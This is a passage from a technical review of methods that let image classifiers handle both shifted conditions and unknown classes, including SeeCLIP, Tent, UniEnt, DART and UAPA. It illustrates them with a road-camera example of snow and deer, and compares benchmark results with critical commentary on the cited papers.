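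$$L_{\text{rep}} = \sum_c \max\big(0,\, \text{sim}(t_u, X_c) - \delta\big), \qquad L_{\text{coh}} = \Big\lVert t_u - \frac{1}{C}\sum_c t_c \Big\rVert^2.$$

The first pushes the unknown prompt away from known images, and the second keeps it near the centre of the known prompts. (The paper prints $\delta - \text{sim}$ in the first, which would pull the prompt towards known images, contrary to its own description.)

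For cars, trucks and buses, the centre is probably something like "vehicle". An unknown prompt near it should match tractors and vans, but it isn't clear that a deer would match that prompt better than the "car" prompt. SeeCLIP is therefore aimed at unknown classes close to the known ones, and its training may not carry over to very different classes.

Wang and colleagues report that SeeCLIP improves on the previous best methods by an average of 3% in accuracy and about 5% in H-score across five benchmarks. The H-score suits SeeCLIP because its unknown prompt removes the need to choose a threshold.

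They also bound the error in the target domain by the sum of four quantities: a weighted average of the source errors, a term for the distances between domains, the lowest error one classifier could achieve on both the target and its closest mixture of sources, and the share of unknown inputs multiplied by the rate at which the model accepts them. If 10% of winter images show deer and the model accepts half of them, the last quantity is 0.05. SeeCLIP can reduce the source errors and the accepted unknowns, but not the distance between snow and the source conditions, which is a property of the data. When that distance is large, the bound is large however good the prompts are.

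### What "unseen" means after pre-training

Without fine-tuning, CLIP scores 96.1% on PACS, higher than the 91.1% MEDIC++ reached after training on three labelled PACS domains. The networks and tests differ, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods, but it does show how much CLIP learned in pretraining. Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of dogs and horses are all common on the web, so sketches held out during fine-tuning aren't new to CLIP.

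The same applies to unknown classes. In the ImageNet test, these are classes left out of the fine-tuning data, but CLIP may have already trained on thousands of captioned pictures of them. In the tests with textures, food and everyday objects, CRoFT and ΔEnergy remove every class that overlaps with the known ones. They also repeat each experiment with different random samples. These controls keep the label lists separate and measure the variation between runs, but they don't limit what CLIP's pre-training data contained.

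How much this matters depends on the use. If a road camera will record snow and deer, a model already trained on images of both has an advantage, and the test results may carry over. The results are a poor guide to performance on images from a new medical scanner, or of a type of vehicle that didn't exist when CLIP was trained. The exposure affects comparisons with networks trained from scratch most, and affects comparisons between methods that start from the same CLIP model less, because those methods all share it.

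Lin and colleagues argue that nobody can verify whether a category is unseen when developers keep their training data private. They therefore define OOD by how weakly a model is likely to have learned something. Their benchmark contains about 40,000 yes-or-no questions on images of common categories. The object in each image either looks unusual, as a truck with a crushed front would, or is incidental to the scene, as a small car behind a wedding party would be.

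Several CLIP-like models select the images, and people then check the selection. An image counts as hard if all the models score it as OOD, and as simple if only some do. Ten recent open and closed vision-language models did consistently worse on these images than on ordinary ones. Large-scale pre-training therefore hasn't removed the problem of familiar objects in unfamiliar forms.

The size of such a drop needs careful interpretation, because the selection favors images on which similar models already perform poorly. An incidental object is also not a covariate shift in the same sense as snow or a new camera. Because the categories are common, the benchmark tests recognition, not the rejection of unknown classes.

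Lin and colleagues report that, for models with public training data, that data has negligible overlap in meaning with their benchmark. Researchers could apply a stricter version of this control to CRoFT, ΔEnergy and SeeCLIP by training one small CLIP model on data with all sketches and pictures of horses removed, training another on the full data, and fine-tuning both in the same way. The differences between the two models in accuracy on sketches and in detection of horses would show how much of the result comes from pre-training exposure.

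## Updating the model during use when unknown classes are present

The first snowfall may arrive before the road-camera team has collected any winter images, leaving it with only the trained network and the incoming frames. Test-time adaptation updates the network on those frames without labels and usually without the training data, whereas domain adaptation trains on source and target data together. Test-time adaptation can work very well when every frame shows a known class. But if some frames show deer, which are not a known class, the same updates can train the network to classify deer as cars.

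### How Tent adapts

The method that most later work builds on comes from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*. It lowers the entropy of the network's predictions,

$$H(x) = -\sum_k p_k(x) \log p_k(x),$$

which makes them more confident. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the researchers found that predictions with lower entropy were more often correct, so confidence can partly stand in for the missing labels.

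Tent changes only the batch normalisation layers, whose adjustable weights make up less than 1% of the network. For a value $z$ in one channel, such a layer outputs $\gamma(z-\mu)/\sigma + \beta$. Tent handles each batch of test images in three steps:

1. Compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from the batch, in place of the values stored during training.
2. Predict the classes.
3. Move $\gamma$ and $\beta$ one gradient step towards lower entropy.

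Because the prediction comes before the gradient step, each update affects only later batches.

On the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-10, new normalisation statistics alone reduced error from 40.8% to 17.3%, and Tent reduced it to 14.3%. In this test, Tent first updated the network on the images and then predicted their classes again. All of these images belonged to known classes. Even without unknown classes, Tent raised error from 71.3% to 79.8% when a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers.

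### What a deer does to the update

The derivative of the entropy with respect to a logit is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial f_k} = -p_k\,(\log p_k + H),$$

so a gradient step raises the logit of every class whose probability is above $e^{-H}$ and lowers the rest. Suppose the network gives a deer probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for car, truck and bus. The entropy is 1.03 and the cut-off is 0.36, so "car" goes up and the other two go down. If training could move the logits directly, one step of size 1 would raise the probability of "car" from 0.50 to 0.56, and the next step would raise it further.

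The deer also has too much influence. A snowy car that the model already labels "car" with probability 0.98 moves the logits only about half as far as this deer. All the images share the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so an update based on the deer changes the predictions for every later vehicle.

Unknown inputs also distort the normalisation. Suppose a channel averages 2 on vehicles and 6 on deer. If a batch contains only vehicles, subtracting the batch mean centres them at 0. If half the batch shows deer, the batch mean is 4 and the vehicles average −2 before scaling, which may be a value the later layers rarely received in training.

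Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, blame both effects for the failure of existing methods. Their results suggest that the entropy steps do more harm. They tested on batches that were half corrupted CIFAR-10 images and half corrupted house numbers from SVHN, going through 15 corruptions without resetting the network. The unadapted network had an accuracy of 81.73% and an AUROC of 77.89. New normalisation statistics alone raised these to 84.20% and 80.40, even though half the images used to compute the statistics were house numbers. Tent lowered them to 79.38% and 65.39.

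### Choosing which inputs to learn from

Most remedies try to exclude inputs from unknown classes from the update. EATA uses the simplest filter: it updates only on inputs whose prediction entropy is below a threshold.

SAR begins with the same kind of filter, then drops inputs whose gradients are unstable. It also looks for weights in a flat region of the entropy loss, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes, by minimising the worst entropy within a small distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

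$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \leq \rho} H(x; \theta + \epsilon).$$

In a flat region, one bad step does little damage. SAR's designers were concerned with small batches and mixed conditions, not with unknown classes.

SoTTA keeps a memory of inputs with high-confidence predictions and updates only on those. This rule can select the wrong inputs. In the example with invented logits near the start of this report, the network gave "car" a probability of 0.88 for the deer and 0.67 for the snowy car, so a threshold of 0.8 would admit the deer and exclude the snowy car.

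OSTTA compares the network's confidence on each input before and after an update, and drops the input if confidence has fallen. Each update combines the gradients of many inputs. If most of them show vehicles, the update should make the network more confident on vehicles, and may make it less confident on a deer, an unknown class whose gradient points in a different direction. But when deer fill half the batch and their gradients agree, they strongly influence the update, so the network's confidence on them may not fall and OSTTA may keep them.

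UniEnt, the method of Gao and colleagues, also learns from the inputs it rejects. It keeps a frozen copy of the original network and computes how closely an image's features match the nearest class prototype, a point that represents one known class. It rescales these similarities to run from 0 to 1 and fits two bell curves to them. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that image $x$ belongs to the curve with the higher mean. UniEnt treats the image as known if $\pi(x)$ is at least 0.5, and minimises

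$$\text{average } H \text{ of presumed known} - \lambda_1 \big(\text{average } H \text{ of presumed unknown}\big) - \lambda_2 H(\bar p),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average prediction over the batch. The last term discourages the network from putting every image in one class. UniEnt+ replaces the hard split with weights, so each image's entropy counts with weight $\pi(x) - \lambda_1(1-\pi(x))$. With $\lambda_1 = 1$, an image with $\pi = 0.9$ has a weight of 0.8 and becomes more confident, while one with $\pi = 0.3$ has a weight of −0.4 and becomes less so.

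UniEnt always fits two curves, even when a batch contains only vehicles. Some of the snowy cars may fall under the lower curve, and training would then make the network less certain about them.

A different kind of remedy is to replace the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class, $1/(1+e^{-f_k})$. Softmax probabilities must add up to 1, so with three classes, at least one always gets a third or more. For a deer with logits −3, −4 and −4, the softmax gives 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, while the sigmoids give 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02. Lowering the entropy of each sigmoid pushes probabilities below 0.5 towards 0 and those above 0.5 towards 1. Each update would therefore make this deer easier to reject, but if a deer started with 0.6 for "car", the updates would still raise that probability.

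### The Li and Shelhamer benchmark

Papers on these methods have mostly focused on known-class accuracy. In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) measured both known-class accuracy and detection of unknown classes for all of these methods. In the main test, each batch has equal numbers of corrupted CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, and the network is reset to its original weights before each new corruption. FPR95 fits the combined task better here than in much earlier work because the threshold has to accept 95% of the corrupted known images rather than 95% of the clean ones.

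The sigmoid version of Tent uses a last layer retrained on the clean training data. Its accuracy on clean images was almost unchanged (93.90%, compared with 93.91%), whereas switching to sigmoids without retraining lowered accuracy to 89.28%. SAR was run with batch normalisation for comparability, although its designers advise against this.

| Method | Accuracy on shifted inputs (%) | AUROC | FPR95 (%) | OSCR |
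|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 81.74 | 77.89 | 79.46 | 68.44 |
| Tent | 85.26 | 70.02 | 82.73 | 63.74 |
| SoTTA | 86.28 | 68.13 | 88.76 | 63.68 |
| OSTTA | 85.13 | 74.48 | 79.86 | 67.50 |
| SAR | 85.46 | 80.91 | 75.17 | 73.29 |
| Sigmoid Tent | 85.08 | 83.01 | 72.06 | 74.65 |
| UniEnt | 84.64 | 87.22 | 61.34 | 77.44 |
| UniEnt+ | 84.45 | 87.43 | 60.70 | 77.45 |

Accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing an adaptation method, because the adapted networks are all between 84% and 87% accurate but their AUROCs span 19 points. SoTTA has the highest accuracy but the lowest AUROC. Tent, SoTTA and OSTTA all have a lower OSCR than the unadapted network.

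Part of the benefit of sigmoid outputs comes before any adaptation. They raise the unadapted network's AUROC to 80.63, and adaptation adds 2.4 points. With softmax outputs, adaptation lowers AUROC by almost 8 points.

### What happens once there is a threshold

The accuracies in the table include every known image, even those that a detector would reject. Li and Shelhamer therefore also set a threshold that gives the highest average of two rates: the share of known images that the system accepts and labels correctly, and the share of unknown images that it rejects. The table gives both rates in percent, using either entropy or the largest class probability as the score.

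| Method | Known, entropy | Unknown, entropy | Known, probability | Unknown, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 70.19 | 59.79 | 74.81 | 49.22 |
| SoTTA | 72.98 | 43.97 | 76.63 | 36.84 |
| OSTTA | 69.43 | 65.24 | 74.20 | 53.90 |
| SAR | 66.08 | 78.50 | 72.25 | 66.51 |
| Sigmoid Tent | 62.12 | 60.70 | 69.88 | 79.67 |
| UniEnt | 65.22 | 89.54 | 70.84 | 84.08 |
| UniEnt+ | 64.87 | 90.08 | 70.53 | 81.96 |

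With entropy as the score, UniEnt+ rejects 90% of the house numbers, but its accuracy on known images falls from 84.45% to 64.87% because it also rejects about a fifth of them despite having labelled them correctly. SoTTA keeps more of the known images but also accepts more than half of the house numbers. Li and Shelhamer conclude that entropy is generally the better score, but sigmoid Tent does far better with the largest probability as the score.

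Whether the tradeoff in UniEnt+ is worthwhile depends on how common unknown inputs are. If they made up 5% of the stream and these rates stayed the same, UniEnt+ would handle 66% of all inputs correctly, compared with 80% if it never rejected anything. A team with so few deer would want a different threshold, unless missing one had serious consequences.

Choosing the threshold on four other corruptions gave the same values as choosing it on the test corruptions, but choosing it still requires a labelled set of images from known and unknown classes.

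Li and Shelhamer also checked how well each method's own filter separates known images from the house numbers. SAR's filter stops only 9% of the house numbers, so its AUROC of 80.91 must come mostly from something else, perhaps the search for flat regions. OSTTA's filter stops 53% of the house numbers, and 52% of the known images pass it with the right label, so it is not much better than chance. SoTTA's filter stops 68% of the house numbers, yet SoTTA has the worst AUROC, probably because the network is most confident about the house numbers that get through, and the updates make it more confident still.

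### When the unknown classes resemble the known ones

UniEnt lost its lead when Li and Shelhamer used corrupted CIFAR-100 images as the unknown inputs instead of house numbers, which look nothing like the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. Its AUROC fell from 87.22 to 81.50, about the same as sigmoid Tent's 81.43, and its OSCR was slightly lower than sigmoid Tent's. UniEnt separates images by their similarity to known classes, so it works less well when an unknown object looks like a known one.

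For methods that treat unknown images like known ones, unknown images did less harm when they were closer to the known ones. Tent's AUROC was 77.02 with CIFAR-100 and 70.02 with house numbers, and SoTTA's was 77.65 and 68.13. (The paper's text reports that rejection got worse for every method, but in its entropy results the share of unknown images rejected rose for both Tent and SoTTA.) Tent's accuracy on known images followed a similar pattern, at 87.93% with no unknown images, 87.23% with CIFAR-100 and 85.27% with house numbers. Closer images may do less harm because the network can still learn something useful about blur from a blurred photograph of an unfamiliar animal.

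With no unknown images in the stream, UniEnt's accuracy was 83.84%, four points below Tent's and lower than its own accuracy with either kind of unknown image. One would expect this if UniEnt splits a batch into known and unknown images even when all of them are known.

### ImageNet-C

The next test is much harder. It runs a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet images with the most severe corruptions, mixed with an equal number of corrupted images from ImageNet-O, whose classes are new but related to ImageNet's. The network is never reset.

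| Method | Accuracy on shifted inputs (%) | AUROC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.2 | 43.5 | 12.0 |
| Tent | 5.6 | 42.7 | 3.0 |
| Sigmoid Tent | 7.0 | 45.2 | 3.9 |
| SoTTA | 3.9 | 47.1 | 2.1 |
| SAR | 26.3 | 41.0 | 14.4 |
| OSTTA | 38.3 | 43.0 | 23.0 |
| UniEnt | 35.5 | 50.1 | 24.1 |
| UniEnt+ | 36.6 | 47.1 | 23.6 |

No method here detects unknown classes better than guessing. OSTTA and the two versions of UniEnt roughly double the accuracy, while Tent and SoTTA cause it to collapse. Unknown inputs aren't the main cause, because Tent reached only 9.64% even when every image belonged to a known class. They do make the collapse worse, since Tent's best accuracy was 2.46% when the unknown images were textures.

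Sigmoid Tent collapses too, so its good results on CIFAR-10 don't carry over to a long stream with a thousand classes.

The ranking changes again when the known images are artistic renditions from ImageNet-R and the unknown images are ordinary photographs from ImageNet-O. SoTTA had an AUROC of 78.01, far above every other method, and UniEnt had 39.16. In this test, only the known images have an unusual style. UniEnt probably misclassifies the photographs as known, because its similarity score compares images with prototypes from a network trained on photographs. It would then raise the entropy of the artistic renditions. The paper doesn't examine why SoTTA does so well.

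### More deer, or deer in bursts

The share of unknown images in a real stream doesn't stay fixed at half, so Li and Shelhamer varied it in each ImageNet-C batch. As it rose from 25% to 75%, OSTTA's accuracy fell from 40.1% to 35.0% and UniEnt's from 36.7% to 32.4%. They report that every measure gets worse, but UniEnt's AUROC improved from 47.2 to 53.6.

They also tested batches made up entirely of unknown images, placing one, two or three between successive batches of known images. Accuracy fell only slightly as the number of unknown batches increased, and they conclude that the methods are sensitive to mixed batches but largely insensitive to separate ones. Their figures for UniEnt and OSTTA support a simpler interpretation based on the overall share of unknown images. One unknown batch per known batch makes the stream 50% unknown, and three make it 75%. The table compares accuracy in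 percent at equal overall shares.

| Method | 50% unknown, mixed | 50% unknown, separate | 75% unknown, mixed | 75% unknown, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEnt | 35.5 | 35.7 | 32.4 | 32.5 |
| UniEnt+ | 36.6 | 36.7 | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| OSTTA | 38.3 | 37.8 | 35.0 | 35.1 |
| SAR, batch normalisation | 26.3 | 13.9 | 18.4 | 19.2 |
| SAR, group normalisation | 30.2 | 31.4 | 28.7 | 31.4 |

For the first three methods, the arrangement makes almost no difference and only the total share matters. SAR with batch normalisation is erratic in both arrangements.

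Group normalisation computes its statistics within each image, so an image of a deer can't affect the values for an image of a car in the same batch. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, has the same property. Across the three shares of unknown images, SAR's accuracy varied by 11 points with batch normalisation, 7 with group normalisation, and 2 in a vision transformer with layer normalisation. The paper's results section describes layer normalisation as the most stable, which agrees with these figures, but its conclusion names group normalisation instead. The transformer also had much higher accuracy (about 54%) and AUROC (about 69). However, it differs from the ResNet in much more than its normalisation, and without an unadapted transformer for comparison, it's unclear how much SAR contributed.

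### DART moves the score and leaves the network alone

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, freeze the network and adapt only the OOD score. Their method, DART, keeps two points in the network's feature space, one for the average known input and one for the average unknown input. If an image's features lie at a distance $d_{\text{known}}$ from the first and $d_{\text{unknown}}$ from the second, its score is

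$$\frac{d_{\text{unknown}}}{d_{\text{known}} + d_{\text{unknown}}},$$

and a high value means "accept".

DART places the two points by splitting the first batch by each image's largest softmax probability. For each later batch, it computes the scores and splits the images into two groups at the threshold that best separates them. It drops images unusually far from their group's point, averages the rest of each group, and moves each point a fifth of the way towards its group's average. It does this at several layers and averages the scores, because noise and blur affect different layers.

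Suppose the features have one dimension, with the known point at 0 and the unknown point at 10. A car at 2 scores 0.8 and a deer at 9 scores 0.1. If snow moves every image up by 4, the car's score drops to 0.4. Moving both points up by 4 restores the original scores. If DART keeps splitting the images correctly, it moves the points about 90% of that distance in ten batches.

With ImageNet as the known classes and 15 corruptions applied to all images, DART had an average AUROC of 89.05 over five unknown sets, compared with 80.01 for ODIN, the best competing score. DART's AUROC ranged from 99.43 on textures to 66.63 on ImageNet-O. On CLIP, its AUROC was 96.30, compared with 84.18 for LoCoOp, and its FPR95 was 8.76%, compared with 57.45% for the best alternative. On corrupted CIFAR-100, the OODD score had a higher AUROC than DART (83.56, compared with 77.69), but OODD stores features from the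 training set and needs about 5 GB of memory on ImageNet, where DART needs 0.04 MB.

Lee and colleagues compute AUROC and FPR95 within each batch and average the results. This suits a score whose overall level drifts, because no single threshold has to work for the whole stream.

### Where two moving points go wrong

DART needs enough inputs from both known and unknown classes. With a ResNet-50 and iNaturalist images as the unknown inputs, its AUROC was 96.46 when unknown inputs made up 50% of each batch and 70.31 when they made up 10%. Starting with five balanced batches and moving the points more slowly raised AUROC to 96.21 at 10% and kept it at 89.20 at 1%. A road camera can't count on a balanced start, because that would require many deer to appear on the first day.

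The unknown inputs also need to form one group. DART still worked with two unknown sets at once, but its AUROC fell to 68.08 with all five.

DART failed when Lee and colleagues corrupted the known images more heavily than the unknown ones. With known images at the highest severity and unknown images at the lowest, the AUROC was 0.29 out of 100, because DART had separated the two groups almost perfectly but labelled them the wrong way round. To guard against this, DART compares its two points every ten batches with the average of the images that have a high softmax probability, and swaps them if the "known" point is much further away. But the network was probably less confident about the badly corrupted known images than about the clearer unknown ones, so the safeguard didn't trigger.

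DART relies on softmax confidence to decide which of its two groups is the known one. Lee and colleagues consider uneven corruption unlikely when all the images come from one place. But fog can corrupt such images unevenly, because it obscures a distant car much more than a deer just in front of the camera.

### Uncertainty-aware prototypes

Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, return to updating the network. Their method, UAPA, keeps UniEnt's idea of lowering entropy for presumed known inputs and raising it for presumed unknown ones, but decides which is which by adding two scores. The first measures how far an image's features, computed by a frozen copy of the network, point away from every class's weights in the last layer. The second is

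$$U(x) = \frac{K}{\sum_k \big[\log(1 + e^{f_k(x)}) + 1\big]},$$

for $K$ known classes, rescaled within the batch. It is high when the logits are low overall. For the snowy car and the deer with the invented logits, $U$ is 0.32 and 0.34, so the deer is slightly more suspicious, whereas energy and the softmax probability rank the two the other way round. The margin is tiny, which is a good reason to add a second score.

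UAPA also builds a prototype for each known class from the features of presumed known images in the stream, and refreshes it every ten batches. An extra loss pulls presumed known images towards the prototype of their predicted class and pushes presumed unknown images away from their nearest prototype. If the initial decision about whether an image is known or unknown is wrong, this loss reinforces the mistake.

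The next table gives results without resets. UniEnt and UAPA both extend Tent here. The unknown inputs for both CIFAR sets are corrupted images of house numbers. FPR95 is in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C FPR95 | CIFAR-10-C OSCR | CIFAR-100-C FPR95 | CIFAR-100-C OSCR | Tiny-ImageNet-C OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 79.47 | 68.44 | 94.97 | 39.87 | 15.81 |
| Tent | 95.76 | 58.27 | 93.54 | 36.25 | 17.48 |
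| SAR | 96.13 | 56.79 | 83.56 | 48.68 | 24.99 |
| OSTTA | 76.98 | 64.98 | 82.78 | 51.23 | 25.54 |
| UniEnt | 37.25 | 80.24 | 57.17 | 55.95 | 27.75 |
| UAPA | 13.57 | 82.27 | 27.59 | 58.08 | 28.10 |

UAPA accepts far fewer images of house numbers than UniEnt and has a modest lead in OSCR. On the two CIFAR sets, most of that lead comes from components other than its new way of separating the inputs. When Hu and colleagues replaced that step with UniEnt's two-curve filter, the average OSCR was 69.42, compared with 70.18 for the full method and 68.10 for UniEnt. All the results use one random seed, so the lead of 0.35 points on Tiny-ImageNet-C may be due to chance.

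The comparison also leaves out UniEnt's strongest version. Gao and colleagues reported an average OSCR of 70.49 on the two CIFAR sets when they added UniEnt to EATA instead of to Tent, slightly above UAPA's 70.18. However, the two papers used different set-ups, which can affect the scores a lot. EATA alone has an AUROC of 84.32 on corrupted CIFAR-10 in one paper and 55.43 in the other.

When the unknown classes came from the same dataset as the known ones, UAPA's AUROC was 64.30, only 1.4 points above the next best method, and its FPR95 was 88.03%. UAPA had the highest OSCR at every share of unknown inputs from 10% to 90%, but Hu and colleagues didn't test shares below 10%.

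### Updating the classifier or only the score

Tests of both kinds of method use the same network and images when the known classes are corrupted CIFAR-100 and the unknown inputs are corrupted house numbers. A score-only method can't change any labels, so its accuracy matches the unadapted network's.

| Method | What it updates | Accuracy on shifted inputs (%) | AUROC | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
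| DART | Score | 53.25 | 79.82 | 48.60 |
| OODD | Score | 53.25 | 87.42 | 43.11 |
| UniEnt with Tent | Classifier | 59.07 | 89.28 | 51.14 |
| UAPA with Tent | Classifier | 60.14 | 93.26 | 27.59 |

UAPA is clearly ahead on all three measures, but the comparison is rough because the metrics for DART and OODD are averaged over batches. The comparison also uses only one kind of unknown input, and an easy one.

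Mistakes are easier to undo in DART than in Tent. If DART swaps its two points, it rejects the cars and accepts the deer, but the network's weights don't change and the team can restart the tracking at once. If Tent updates the network on deer for an afternoon, the network also gets worse at labeling cars, and the team has to restore the original weights and lose whatever the network had correctly learned about snow. DART also needs no gradient computation, which matters on a small device in a camera.

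On severe corruptions, though, a fixed classifier's accuracy limits the OSCR that any detection score can achieve. Even with perfect detection, the unadapted ResNet-50 would have an OSCR of 18.2 on ImageNet-C, because it labels only 18.2% of the known images correctly. OSTTA reached 23.0 on the same benchmark, even though its detection was worse than guessing.

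## Whether combined methods beat specialised ones

Instead of using a combined method, a team could train the most robust classifier it can and, without modifying it further, use the best available OOD score to decide which predictions to accept. A combined method is worth its extra complexity only if it does better than this pair of specialised parts.

Most papers don't compare combined methods with a specialised detector and a specialised generalisation method used together. They test detectors on a plainly trained network and generalisation methods with a basic detection score, so each specialised method is strong at one task but relies on a default for the other.

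### What a fair test requires

A fair comparison requires every method to use the same network and pre-training. In Wang and colleagues' MEDIC++ experiments on PACS, the open-set specialist ARPL had a lower OSCR than plain training when both used a ResNet-50 (78.74 compared with 79.97), but a higher one when both used GFNet (81.77 compared with 80.41). *OSLoPrompt* (2025), which adapts CLIP using one or five labelled images per class, reports higher H-scores for rival methods built on CLIP than for those that aren't. The difference may be due more to CLIP's pre-training than to the methods.

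A fair comparison of combined and specialised methods also requires training both on the same data. SCONE beat the generalisation method Mixup on noisy CIFAR-10 images, but half of SCONE's wild data consisted of noisy images, and Mixup was trained without any.

The rejection threshold should come from one rule that uses no test labels, or the test should use OSCR, which also makes it possible to see where a gain comes from. If $a$ is accuracy on known classes, and $A_{\text{correct}}$ is the probability that a random correctly labelled input looks less suspicious than a random unknown one, then the area under the OSCR curve is

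$$\text{OSCR} = a \cdot A_{\text{correct}}.$$

A method can therefore raise OSCR by labelling more images correctly, even if its ranking of known and unknown inputs stays the same.

Finally, a combined method should be compared with the best generalisation method, paired with the OOD score that suits it best. Bai and colleagues gave Mixup, IRM and VREx the energy score. Mixup was the most accurate of the three under noise, at 79.17%, but its AUROC against house numbers was 18.78. If that figure is right, reversing the score would give 81.22, so the network evidently contained useful information about the house numbers and energy was the wrong score for extracting it. Mahalanobis distance worked well on the plainly trained network in the same paper, but the comparison doesn't include it on the Mixup network.

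### Three claims that papers run together

"Outperforms specialised methods" can mean three things:

1. The combined method beats each specialist at the other specialist's task.
2. It beats each specialist at that specialist's own task.
3. It beats the two specialists used together.

Beating a specialised method at a task it wasn't designed for is a low bar. Mahalanobis distance, for example, is used to detect out-of-distribution inputs, not to classify cars in snow. Beating each specialised method at its own task is much harder, but it still doesn't establish that the combined method beats the two used together. Suppose a combined method has an accuracy of 80% under covariate shift and a detection AUROC of 85. The best generalisation method has an accuracy of 78%, and the best detection score has an AUROC of 84 on a network with standard training. The combined method wins both comparisons.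 But the same detection score might reach 90 on the more robust network produced by the generalisation method, and that pair would then be two points worse at classification and five points better at detection.

In the OpenOOD v1.5 tests, the SHE score was much better at detecting unknown classes similar to the training classes when the network was trained with AugMix. Other pairings of a training method and a detection score can do harm, such as Mixup with energy. A combined method could therefore beat a badly matched pair without being the best at either task.

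### Nine generalisation methods against DAML

The broadest direct test is in Noguchi and Shirakawa's *Simple Domain Generalization Methods are Strong Baselines for Open Domain Generalization*, which compares DAML (the ensemble method with one network per source domain) against plain training, ARPL and nine domain-generalisation methods. Earlier work had tested only two of the nine, MLDG and RSC, on open domain generalisation.

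Every method started from a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet and ran three times for up to 100 epochs, with early stopping based on validation accuracy. All the methods used default hyperparameters without individual tuning, and rejected an image when every known class had a probability below $\delta$.

The source domains had different class lists in all three tests. The PACS and Office-Home tests used versions of those datasets with some classes removed from some domains. For Multi-Datasets, the sources were product photos from Amazon, photographs from STL-10 and synthetic images from VisDA2017, and the targets were clip art, sketches, paintings and photographs from DomainNet.

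The two strongest generalisation methods, CORAL and MMD, are among the simplest. Each adds one penalty to the classification loss. With $M$ source domains and $C_i$ for the covariance matrix of the features in domain $i$, CORAL's penalty is

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j}\lVert C_i - C_j\rVert_F^2,$$

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. Suppose two features have a variance of 2 in both sun and rain, and a covariance of 1 in sun and 0 in rain. The matrices differ by 1 in two entries, so this pair of domains has a squared distance of 2. Training reduces it by making the features vary together in the same way in both conditions. MMD penalises differences between the whole feature distributions, not just their covariances.

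The table gives accuracy on known classes and H-score, both in percent and averaged over four target domains.

| Method | PACS accuracy | PACS H-score | Office-Home accuracy | Office-Home H-score | Multi-Datasets accuracy | Multi-Datasets H-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 49.69 | 45.56 | 53.22 | 50.13 | 45.10 | 47.01 |
| ARPL | 52.39 | 45.47 | 49.73 | 47.94 | 42.44 | 44.15 |
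| ANDMask | 53.11 | 37.57 | 49.87 | 47.77 | 41.20 | 41.77 |
| DANN | 51.49 | 42.90 | 53.02 | 49.23 | 41.54 | 42.01 |
| DIFEX | 47.27 | 33.94 | 49.62 | 47.41 | 39.08 | 41.83 |
| MLDG | 48.75 | 46.14 | 51.83 | 50.53 | 39.69 | 43.16 |
| Mixup | 51.96 | 45.88 | 53.79 | 51.03 | 43.67 | 44.26 |
| RSC | 49.98 | 42.33 | 49.27 | 47.85 | 38.65 | 40.36 |
| VREx | 50.10 | 45.25 | 53.18 | 50.13 | 45.34 | 46.44 |
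| CORAL | 58.17 | 52.79 | 57.31 | 53.26 | 46.58 | 48.35 |
| MMD | 57.74 | 51.80 | 56.91 | 52.79 | 46.50 | 48.24 |
| DAML | 67.50 | 55.46 | 56.65 | 53.72 | 46.35 | 48.15 |

On Office-Home and Multi-Datasets, CORAL and MMD score within a point of DAML on both measures. On PACS, DAML is over nine points more accurate than CORAL, but its H-score is only 2.7 points higher. The standard deviation of that H-score over the three runs is 4.3, so DAML's advantage on this joint measure is uncertain. When photographs are the target, DAML is about ten points more accurate than CORAL but has a lower H-score (63.68 compared with 70.53).

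The result depends heavily on which specialised methods are used for comparison. On Multi-Datasets, ARPL and the other seven generalisation methods all had lower H-scores than plain training. A comparison of DAML with only those methods would show a clear win for the combined method.

CORAL, MMD and DAML gained mostly on classes that appeared in only one or two source domains. On Office-Home classes that appeared in all three source domains, they did worse than plain training. Their main benefit may be to help the network apply what it learned about a class in one domain to the same class in another, such as recognising a truck in rain after training on trucks at night. A team whose training data includes every class in every domain may see a smaller gain.

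### Adding DAML's parts to CORAL and MMD

Noguchi and Shirakawa then added parts of DAML to the two simple methods. The ensemble versions train one network per source domain, give that domain three times the weight, and average the networks' outputs. Further versions add DAML's mixing of features from several domains, or its distillation from the other networks. Training times are for one epoch on one A100 graphics processor.

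| Method | PACS accuracy (%) | PACS H-score | Office-Home H-score | Multi-Datasets H-score | Seconds per epoch, PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 58.17 | 52.79 | 53.26 | 48.35 | 10.3 |
| CORAL, ensemble | 59.50 | 43.23 | 53.46 | 49.13 | 13.9 |
| CORAL, ensemble and mixing | 68.27 | 53.86 | 53.96 | 49.43 | 17.3 |
| CORAL, ensemble and distillation | 66.25 | 53.10 | 53.86 | 48.34 | 17.2 |
| MMD, ensemble and mixing | 67.52 | 55.53 | 53.61 | 47.67 | 19.2 |
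| DAML | 67.50 | 55.46 | 53.72 | 48.15 | 32.9 |
| DAML without mixing or distillation | 64.91 | 53.73 | 53.59 | 48.42 | 24.6 |

With an ensemble and mixing added, both simple methods match DAML on PACS in little more than half the training time, so DAML's meta-learning is probably unnecessary. But the methods are no longer purely specialised after these additions, and the result doesn't show that a generalisation method with a confidence threshold is enough on PACS.

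Using the ensemble alone lowered CORAL's H-score on PACS by almost ten points but slightly raised accuracy. Averaging several networks changes the confidence of the predictions, so the threshold may have been poorly suited to the ensemble. The paper doesn't report OSCR, which would show whether detection itself got worse.

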